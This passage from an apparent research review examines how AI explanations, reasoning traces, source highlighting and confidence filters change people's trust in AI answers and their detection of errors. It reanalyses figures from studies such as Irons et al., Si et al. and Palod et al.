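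The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = .08). People with passages or explanations worked faster and reported a lower workload than people with the article. A company that measured only time, accuracy and workload might choose the explanation, which saved 20 seconds per answer.

Only 70 percent of the answers were right, but people who were shown explanations accepted 86.5 percent. Even if they accepted every right answer, they also accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

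### How many errors each group caught

The published averages are enough for a closer estimate. Let *h* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *e* their error detection. With 30 percent of the answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3e

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − e)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *h* and leaves 0.6e − 0.3, so

e = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

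For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.41. The same steps give error detection for the other groups, and substituting *e* into the first line gives *h*.

| Calculated from the averages | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Errors missed per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
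| Right answers rejected per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

These figures are calculations, not results that Irons and colleagues reported. If 28 or 32 percent of the answers had been wrong instead of 30, the estimates of error detection would change by about two points at most.

The researchers' own analysis is consistent with these figures. Its bar chart shows that the explanation group had the lowest accuracy on the wrong answers. That group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passage group, although the text misprints the group's name in the second comparison. The calculated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points. For these to match the reported effects, individual detection rates would need a standard deviation of roughly 23 to 28 points, which is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

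This is the clearest measured case of trust rising while error detection falls. People who saw the explanation rated their trust in the AI 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw the whole article, but they caught only about two fifths of the errors, compared with about three quarters. Each person used only one kind of aid, so display order could not have caused the difference, whereas it might have in the IBM study. People with explanations were just as confident in their judgements as everyone else.

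Most of the change was in people's willingness to accept answers. The response bias, c, which is lower when people accept more readily, works out at −0.35 with the article, −0.07 with the passages and −1.15 with the explanation. The corresponding values of d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, are 1.97, 1.87 and 1.83. The last value is uncertain because the explanation group accepted nearly every right answer, but there is no sign that the explanation improved people's judgment. People with the passages caught more errors than people with the article, partly because the passages made them reject more answers of every kind.

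The explanation probably also saved less time than it appears to, because the times cover only correct judgements. In about 85 percent of the explanation group's correct judgements, people accepted a right answer rather than rejecting a wrong one, compared with 74 percent in the article group. Agreeing with an explanation that supports a right answer is presumably quicker than finding a mistake.

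Some users might still prefer the explanation. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5 percent of the time, their accuracy would have been about 95 percent with the explanation, 90 percent with the article and 84 percent with the passages. With the AI in the experiment, the explanation is better than the article only if rejecting a right answer does about twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

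Participants trusted the explanation about as much as other participants trusted the article or the passages, so a questionnaire about the aid would not have revealed the problem. The groups differed in how much they trusted the AI that had extracted the answers. Across all participants, trust in the AI correlated with acceptance at 0.57, while trust in the aid hardly correlated with it (0.06). Participants gave these ratings at the end, so trust in the AI could have led to acceptance or resulted from it, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the two may reinforce each other.

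### Answers that draw on the whole article

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as the location, from synthesised ones, which list several things or summarise part of the article. The three groups (whole article, passages or explanation) did not differ significantly in accuracy on the simple answers. On the synthesised ones, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation, by 0.57 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08).

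The answers about the capercaillie show why a summary is harder to check. In the correct version of the main finding, feeding the birds' predators cut nest losses from 53 to 22 percent and raised chicks per hen by 130 percent. In the wrong version, it raised breeding success by 35 percent and cut predator sightings by 70 percent. Both versions describe the same feeding programme, so a reader has to compare the figures, and an explanation can describe the programme convincingly without helping her do that.

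People with explanations accepted far more of the synthesised answers than people with the article, perhaps because accepting was easier than working through a complicated answer. People with passages accepted fewer than those with the article, and the researchers suggest that they may have rejected answers they could not fully confirm. That is sensible when a source is missing, but it could also lead them to reject a correct list of threats because one threat appeared in a fourth paragraph they were not shown.

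### Finding information and deciding

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation. A machine can help a ship's navigator find information, as radar does by showing nearby vessels, or help her decide, as a steering system does by telling her which way to turn. She may notice a radar error because the display doesn't match what she sees through the window, but if she has got used to following the steering advice, she may no longer be looking. On this account, the passages automated only the search and left the judgement to the participants, while the explanation automated the judgement as well.

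The account builds on what automation researchers call the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, report that their pooled analysis of 18 experiments supported this pattern. Performance during failures suffered most where the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

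That evidence comes mostly from laboratories, and it is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and concluded that the results did not support it. Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the plant failed in that test, while the software advising the operators kept working. Good advice during a fault could well help operators deal with it. They also pointed out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. But they accepted that few of their own 18 experiments involved real operators at work, and called it an open question whether the effect carries over to such settings.

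So automation research makes the account plausible but can't establish it for AI answers. The instructions behind the explanation, the lack of access to the article, and the choice of participants could also have produced the CSIRO experiment's result.

#### Explanations written to defend the answer

The researchers instructed the language model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was false, but they told participants that another AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Someone who believes that an independent checker has approved an answer has good reason to accept it, but the checker these participants relied on had been told to defend the answer.

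For some wrong answers, the model did not comply and instead explained why the answer was wrong. The researchers showed participants those explanations too, so the explanations may have pointed out some of the 41 percent of errors that people caught. People could have caught even fewer if every explanation had defended the answer.

An earlier experiment suggests that neutral instructions would not have removed the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. For each claim, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, ten Wikipedia paragraphs and asked it whether the claim was true and why. It judged about 78 percent of the claims correctly.

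Some participants saw only this explanation, others saw only the ten paragraphs, and a third group saw both. The table separates the claims on which the explanation's verdict was correct from those on which it was wrong. People who did not see the explanation judged the same claims, so the groups can be compared.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
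|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 73 percent of the time with the passages and 74 percent with the explanation, compared with 59 percent with neither. As in the later CSIRO experiment, the explanation gave about the same accuracy in less time, and the average didn't show how often it led people to a wrong answer. The 35 percent is the error detection rate for people who saw the explanation. It is close to the 41 percent estimated for the CSIRO participants, although this model was meant to give the right answer.

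Participants shown wrong explanations did worse than people who saw only the claim. The model probably made its mistakes on harder claims, since even people without any aid did worse on them, but difficulty can't explain the gap because both groups judged the same claims. Participants also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

When people with only the explanation did catch a mistake, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it. A reader without a source can notice a contradiction like this, but not an error in a consistent explanation. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few clues these participants had.

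*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It concludes that raising the score requires relevant information from outside the model. Such information improved the explanations in Si and colleagues' study, where the model judged only 59.5 percent of the claims correctly without the Wikipedia passages. But better explanations also give people more reason to believe the ones that are still wrong.

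#### Explanations without the source text

The CSIRO participants who were given explanations had nothing else to read, so their results may be due more to the missing source than to the verdict. In most products, people can also open the source.

The experiment by Si and colleagues partly tests this, because one group saw both the explanation and the passages. When the explanation was wrong, people were right 35 percent of the time with the explanation alone, 43 percent with both and 54 percent with the passages alone. So the passages seem to have offset only part of the harm from the wrong explanation. The group with both aids did read them, since they took slightly longer than people who had only the passages, and those who overcame a wrong explanation mostly credited the text. But each group had just 16 people, and the differences between 43 percent and the other two figures could both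 be due to chance.

A more recent experiment is more favourable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a claim, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, 64 percent of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people never opened any. Adding an explanation did not increase overreliance, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the passages to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

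They looked at evidence far more often than the ChatGPT users in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Their task was to judge the claims, and the relevant text was one click away. This may be why the explanations did less harm. Another possible reason is that all the participants saw the AI's verdict, with or without an explanation. If the verdict itself persuades people, an explanation might add little. The people who saw only passages in the 2023 experiment got no verdict.

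The thesis also reports that participants who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more. Offering both may therefore help people who are already cautious more than it helps those most likely to accept an error. But this is a correlation with self-reported reliance, and the explanations may have made participants feel more reliant.

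Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a decision, or that argue both for and against an answer. Their experiment combined the effects of a verdict and of fluent text, and the first kind of explanation would help separate them.

#### People with more knowledge or more at stake

The CSIRO participants were members of the public who had no use for a dataset about threatened animals. The researchers suggest that a professional who would have to answer for mistakes in it might be less willing to accept an explanation.

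*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed form of evidence with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Its system splits a chatbot's answer into claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source papers. It shows which of the answer's claims have no support and which points from the papers the answer left out. The comparison version had ordinary citations that opened the exact text from the paper.

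Participants used each version for about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism.

| Average per person | Source citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | .31 |
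| Confidence in own work, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | .53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .03 |

With PaperTrail, trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, but the amount of the draft that participants left unchanged stayed about the same. The CSIRO explanations raised trust. They were required to agree with the answer, whereas PaperTrail can contradict it by marking claims as unsupported. Such a mark is also a kind of verdict, so whether a verdict raises trust may depend on how often it goes against the answer.

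The evidence alone may not explain the lower trust. Participants found PaperTrail cluttered and slow, and those who rated it less usable also tended to trust the model less (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers asked people to rate the model, not the interface, but annoyance with the interface may have affected how they rated the model. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because the system had been too slow for them to engage with it.

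The result for reliance is even harder to interpret, because the study measured reliance by how similar the edited draft was to the original. Rewriting the style and keeping every error would change the score much more than correcting one wrong figure. One participant questioned the chatbot to check its accuracy and then made no edits, which counts as full reliance. The evidence also appeared beside the chatbot's answers, while the score measured changes to a separate draft, so participants could have become more careful about the chatbot without finding anything to correct in the draft.

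Time pressure may have kept others from acting on their doubts. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and one reported relying on the AI more and checking less because of the time limit. The drafts had no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch mistakes.

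## Whether reasoning traces and two-sided explanations expose wrong answers

The explanations in the CSIRO experiment came from a model the researchers had told to defend the answer. A reasoning trace often contains doubts, false starts and corrections, so a reader might find the mistake in it. But people may also accept an answer because the trace looks careful. Irons and colleagues suggested testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer, which give people reasons to doubt the answer as well as reasons to accept it.

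### What users of reasoning models see

DeepSeek R1, an open model, shows its raw reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what seems to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A model can also write an explanation after the answer exists, and users may not be able to tell it from a summary of the trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they sometimes or often read the traces. It also notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the steps, so ordinary users have no established way to check them.

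Even a raw trace may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. Using traces that two open models had written for simple maths problems, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later step. If the step's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants then saw the original trace and chose which of four sentences had influenced a particular step.

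The 80 participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In one problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The step "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not on the sentence that restated the problem.

So people should be careful about using a trace to explain the model's behaviour, but they can still use it to check the answer, as Fok and Weld argued about explanations in general. A reader can check the arithmetic regardless of what caused the model to write each sentence. Both models solved every problem in the test. The test also counted any change in meaning as an influence, even if the deleted sentence had only affected the order of the steps.

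A model may write much of its trace after it has found its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models produced 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning text after first reaching their final answer. In one trace from Palod and colleagues' study, the model solves an integral and picks option A, then writes "But we must be cautious" and repeats a condition it had already confirmed. A reader could mistake this repetition for a second check, although it adds no new evidence.

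### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod and colleagues wanted people to depend on the explanations, so they used problems that most participants could not solve. The problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Each person judged eight DeepSeek R1 answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

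One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong

The researchers' main measure was "false trust", which they defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

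| What people saw | Answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their figures, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. That may be true, but it would mean the explanations helped.

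To measure overreliance, we need the share of *wrong* answers that people accepted. Half the answers were wrong, so if *r* is the share of right answers accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones,

accuracy = ½ × r + ½ × (1 − w)

w = 1 + r − 2 × accuracy

With the answer alone, *w* is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53 percent. The paper also reports this share directly in a separate table, and its figures nearly match the ones calculated here.

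| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, calculated | Wrong answers accepted, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 54.2% |
| Trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 46.9% |

The percentages fit groups of 23 to 25 people, so the small differences probably arise because the paper's tables include slightly different numbers of participants.

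By this measure, the one-sided explanation was the worst of the five and the two-sided explanation the best, while the trace made almost no difference. The groups rank differently on false trust because it also depends on how many right answers people accept. The percentages imply that people who saw only the answers accepted 58 right ones and 52 wrong ones, so their false trust was 52 of 110, or 47.3 percent. People with one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers (58) but also many more right ones (74), so their false trust was lower, at 58 of 132, or 43.9 percent.

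A user can use false trust to estimate how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong, and the share of wrong answers accepted to estimate how many of the AI's errors she will miss.

The same figures cast doubt on the paper's claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative". People shown a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people shown the answer alone, but about the same share of the wrong ones. Calculated from the directly reported acceptance rates, d′ is 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with a trace, and 0.54 with two-sided explanations. The trace group was also more willing than the two-sided group to accept answers in general (c of −0.39 versus −0.19).

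People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either a two-sided explanation or a summary than with the answer alone. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and rejection of wrong ones by about 3, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition that improved both.

With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, most of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers report no significance tests. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided explanations could have lowered acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 21 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7 (a rough 95 percent range). Their 11-point advantage over one-sided explanations could also be due to chance (p ≈ .12). The best-supported result is that traces led people to accept more right answers (p ≈ .03).

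Even these calculations are too favourable, because they treat each person's four judgements as independent. Researchers would need at least 180 people per group to reliably detect a fall of 7 points.

### Explanations that people found helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations and 56.5 percent of the traces, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards.

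Error detection in each case can be worked out from the published percentages:

| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected when people found it helpful | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 8 of 51 (16%) | 38 of 49 (78%) |
| Summary | 18 of 62 (29%) | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| One-sided explanation | 33 of 82 (40%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 36 of 66 (55%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

People caught fewer errors when they found a one-sided explanation helpful than when they did not, but one of these two groups has only 18 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was higher when they found the explanation helpful (60 percent compared with 50 percent) because they accepted more of the right answers.

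For traces, the gap in error detection is too large to dismiss in the same way. But it doesn't prove that finding a trace helpful made people miss errors, because they rated its helpfulness after judging the answer and may have based the rating on whether they had accepted that answer.

The ratings show that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. People found the reasoning trace helpful for 62 of 100 right answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. They found one-sided explanations helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones.

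### What a second side costs

Palod and colleagues do not report reading times. The instructions allowed the model 250 words for each side of a two-sided explanation and 250 words in total for a one-sided explanation, so people may have had up to twice as much to read.

People also rejected some right answers, about 32 percent with two-sided explanations, 26 percent with one-sided ones and 40 percent with the answer alone. Two-sided explanations therefore led people to reject fewer right answers than the answer alone did, but more than one-sided explanations did.

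Whether two-sided explanations are worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in this study, they lead to more correct judgements than one-sided explanations only if the AI is right less than about 64 percent of the time. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, two-sided explanations are the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

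The arguments against an answer can also be hypothetical. The AI solved the integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of ½, without identifying any in the answer itself. A reader who knows some calculus may take this as a good sign, but other readers may see only reasons to worry.

Two-sided explanations may even make people who know the subject doubt themselves. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. Among those who could not solve it at all, traces did slightly better, with 58.9 percent accuracy compared with 56.7 percent. These comparisons are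 even less certain than those between the full groups because the subgroups are smaller.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments for an answer made implausible wrong answers seem more plausible to people, but highly plausible correct answers seem less plausible.

### Which errors a trace can expose

Traces are more useful when people can check each step. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, undergraduates checking school maths identified the exact faulty step 66 percent of the time with plain text and 85 percent with the graph. Every group saw the reasoning in some form, however, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning itself helped.

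*LLM4Trust* (2026) compared answers with and without explanations. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, and a language model's step-by-step explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. These gains are encouraging, but the volunteers may have just agreed more often with a model that was usually right, a problem Bansal and colleagues raised about earlier experiments.

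Some mistakes are much harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture and description of a social situation, with an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers removed an important step from some traces and added contradictions or invented details to others. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

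| Trace | People who reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82) and conclude that people often trust flawed reasoning. But the table is more favourable to traces, since most people noticed contradictions and invented details, and average trust fell by about a point when the trace contained them. However, participants had a direct question prompting them to look for errors, which chatbot users do not have.

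Missing steps are the bigger problem because they leave no false sentence for a reader to notice. They were also the most common type of error when the researchers examined traces from six models.

Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording, but barely changed their trust or agreement.

A trace can also contain no mistakes and still lead to a wrong answer if the AI lacks information that the user has. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who decided whether to hire job candidates. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which affected the correct decision more than the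 other two ratings. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

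Everyone made better decisions with the extra rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning gained less from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people use less of their own knowledge. These people may have gained less partly because the reasoning had already modestly improved their accuracy on the first 20 candidates. But they also deferred to the AI more often after learning exactly what the AI lacked, even though they had made their own decision before seeing its advice.

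Brief and extensive reasoning raised agreement by similar amounts, so shortening the reasoning did not solve the problem. Products that show summaries may have the same problem, although the brief version tested here was the first part of the longer text, not a summary of it.

### A display of the model's internal state

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed people measurements of a chatbot's activations rather than more text. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a conversation. They measured six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

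For each trait, the researchers collected activations from responses that displayed it and from responses that displayed its opposite. Subtracting the second average from the first gave them a direction, **v**. They then calculated a score at each turn of the conversation:

s = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

Here **a** is the activation just before the chatbot replies. The score is positive if the activation points towards the trait and negative if it points towards the opposite.

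In the main comparison, 246 people chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on the six traits. No scores were shown to 81 of them, while 85 saw a chart calculated once before the conversation and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message. People who saw either chart gave ratings 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores than people who saw none. Those who saw the changing chart were 0.32 standard deviations closer than those who saw the fixed one.

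The benchmark favours people who saw the charts, because the researchers compared participants' ratings with the same kind of scores the charts displayed. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they could not simply copy a single reading. But someone who remembered how the chart changed could still do well without understanding the chatbot any better.

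One participant ignored the chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating, +1. The chatbot's average score was −0.38, so this counted as a large error. But the replies sounded supportive, and a user who cares about how the chatbot treats her might consider the rating correct. The researchers had tested the scores against instructions written to produce different levels of each trait. Those tests are good evidence that the scores track the instructions, but they don't establish how empathetic a particular reply is.

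The charts may also have limited overconfidence. Among people who never saw one, confidence in predicting the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27 points. People with charts showed no such increase. Finding an increase in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the changes between groups.

None of the six scores measures whether a statement is true. A chatbot could score well on empathy and honesty and still state the wrong dose of a drug. The experiment did not test whether the charts helped anyone notice such a mistake.

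## Whether filters, off switches and aids on request resolve the conflict

As a compromise, Do and colleagues recommended letting users filter the source marks or turn them off, because participants had felt overwhelmed by them. They added that designers could remove the marks if they cared more about easy checking than about trust. The ratings support removal for that purpose, since participants found the unmarked answer easier to check than either version with source marks, and trusted the system less when they saw it. But nobody in the study could filter the marks or turn them off, so the advice about controls is based on participants' comments.

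Whether a control would help depends on what it changes and who operates it. At least five designs could give people fewer aids, or aids at better moments. The table shows how each might work.

| Design | Attention | Trust | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter: the user sets a score, and only marks beyond it appear | Goes to the remaining marks and away from unmarked text | May rise for unmarked text, which can look approved | Falls, because there are fewer places to check |
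| Off switch: all marks disappear | Returns to the answer itself | Loses whatever the marks added | Less to read, but the user has to find doubtful claims herself |
| Aid on request: it appears after a click | Stays on the answer until the user asks | Changes little unless she asks, though a button may reassure her | One more step for each check |
| Adaptive aid: the system decides what to show each user | Goes where the system expects a mistake | Rises if it was low and falls if it was high | Rises only at certain moments |
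| Forced pause: the user has to wait before she sees the answer or before she can accept it | Stays longer on the question or the answer | May not change at all | Rises every time |

Filters, off switches and aids on request let the user decide what she sees, so they depend on her noticing a problem. The IBM employees knew that the source marks distracted them. The people who priced apartments with the clear model probably didn't know that its dollar values had distracted them from an odd layout, so they would have had no reason to hide the numbers.

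### Filters that leave fewer marks

Do and colleagues had already tried a fixed filter in two designs that coloured only the parts of the answer that scored below 0.5. Neither design differed significantly from full colouring in trust or rated ease of verification. But the answer was only one sentence long, so the filter had little colouring to remove.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built an adjustable filter for long answers. They first watched 12 daily users of language models read such answers. The readers wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and to open the details only when they needed them. One suggested starting with the parts with confidence below 30 or 40, and preferred to keep this information hidden until she asked for it.

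U-Lens estimates the probability that each part of an answer is factually supported, using signals recorded while the model wrote it. For single claims and passages, the priority score is 1 minus this probability. A claim with a 0.3 chance of being supported has a priority of 0.7, so it appears on the user's list if her chosen threshold is 0.7 or lower. Clicking the claim opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Users can also choose how much detail the cards show.

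Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested the system. They imagined that they were preparing background material for a teammate and could make only five checks on each answer. Everyone checked one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| Average per person | Labels on every sentence | U-Lens | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | < .05 |
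| Checks spent on text without an error, of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 | < .001 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% | not significant |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 | < .05 |

With U-Lens, about 97 percent of the items people checked were real errors, compared with 65 percent with the labels. But people judged only 72.5 percent of the checked items correctly, whereas marking every one as an error would have scored about 97 percent. They therefore seem to have misjudged, or left undecided, about a quarter of the errors they checked.

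People probably still confirmed more errors with U-Lens. A score of 72.5 percent on five checks means about 3.6 correct judgements, at least 3.5 of them about real errors. With the labels, people made 3.1 correct judgements, some of them probably about text without errors.

These figures cover only the items people chose to check. One participant said there was "no way" he would verify a sentence U-Lens had not marked, and another said she had not read the unmarked text very carefully. Six of the 18 raised concerns about fragmented reading. One said that when he wasn't in a hurry, he would spend extra effort looking for problems the system had left out.

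A filter can therefore reduce error detection if it leaves too many errors unmarked. Suppose people catch 72.5 percent of marked errors, as in this experiment, but only 10 percent of unmarked ones, and would catch 50 percent of all errors without a filter. If the filter marks a share *m* of the errors, it helps only when

0.725 × m + 0.10 × (1 − m) > 0.50

This requires *m* to be above 0.64, so the filter has to mark almost two thirds of the errors. The 10 and 50 percent figures are assumptions, but the problem is general. A user who raises the threshold to see fewer marks also lowers *m*, and she can't see by how much.

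The experiment also doesn't show whether the adjustable threshold was useful, because Mei and colleagues compared the labels with the whole of U-Lens, which also added a ranked list, smaller marked passages, explanations and advice on how to check. Eight participants complained that the cards with the explanations contained too much information or were repetitive.

### Filters that change the answer

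A filter can also act on the text itself. Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024), in *HILL*, showed nine people a mock-up of a chatbot with a slider that set the minimum confidence of its answer, from 5 to 95 percent. Moving the slider changed the number of direct quotes in a prepared summary of the Cold War. At lower settings, the summary also marked doubtful sentences with phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but ...".

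Five of the nine participants named the slider among their most helpful features. In a ranking of ways to customise the chatbot, it scored 17 points, while the runner-up scored −4. But three people treated it more as a toy. Two of the three people who tried an earlier version misunderstood the slider because they couldn't see why anyone would want a low-probability answer. Leiser and colleagues then added a note explaining that such answers might suit creative tasks.

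One participant liked being able to "choose how creative or safe the AI should be", but that is different from choosing how much help to get with checking. The ratings also can't show whether a working slider would help anyone find an error.

In their experiment with short biographies, Do and Geyer also measured how hiding doubtful text affects trust and judgement. The original biographies contained 34 separate statements on average, and human annotators had labelled 43 percent of them incorrect. Some participants saw "[..]" where the researchers had removed incorrect text. Others saw a vaguer version, in which "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

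| What people saw | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Correct judgements | Tasks in which people opened the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful text highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable text highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful text removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful text made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Trust was significantly higher when the doubtful text was removed or made vague than with any of the other three versions. People in these two groups also judged more statements correctly than people who saw the doubtful text highlighted, but their advantage over people who saw plain text was not significant.

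This looks like a success for hiding errors. Some of the extra trust was deserved, because the edited biographies were more accurate. Readers noticed this and rated them as more correct. There is also no sign that hiding errors made readers less likely to open the source.

However, the test was unusually favourable to hiding. Participants had to judge a statement from the original biography. If it was false, the researchers had removed or blurred it in the edited versions, so participants could reject it just because they hadn't read it. This works only if the filter makes no mistakes, because real software could also remove true statements.

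Suppose a biography has 34 statements, 15 of them wrong. A fairly good filter removes 12 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones. The remaining text has 20 statements, 3 of them wrong, and nothing distinguishes those 3 from the rest. If readers trust the filtered text more, they may be less likely to look for the remaining errors.

Hiding errors also removes evidence about the system. In an earlier study, an AI's citation of a non-existent article reminded a participant to verify things. A filter that removed the citation would also have removed the reminder. Similarly, if a filter deletes a wrong date for the architect's move to Paris, a reader who knows the right date loses the chance to notice the error.

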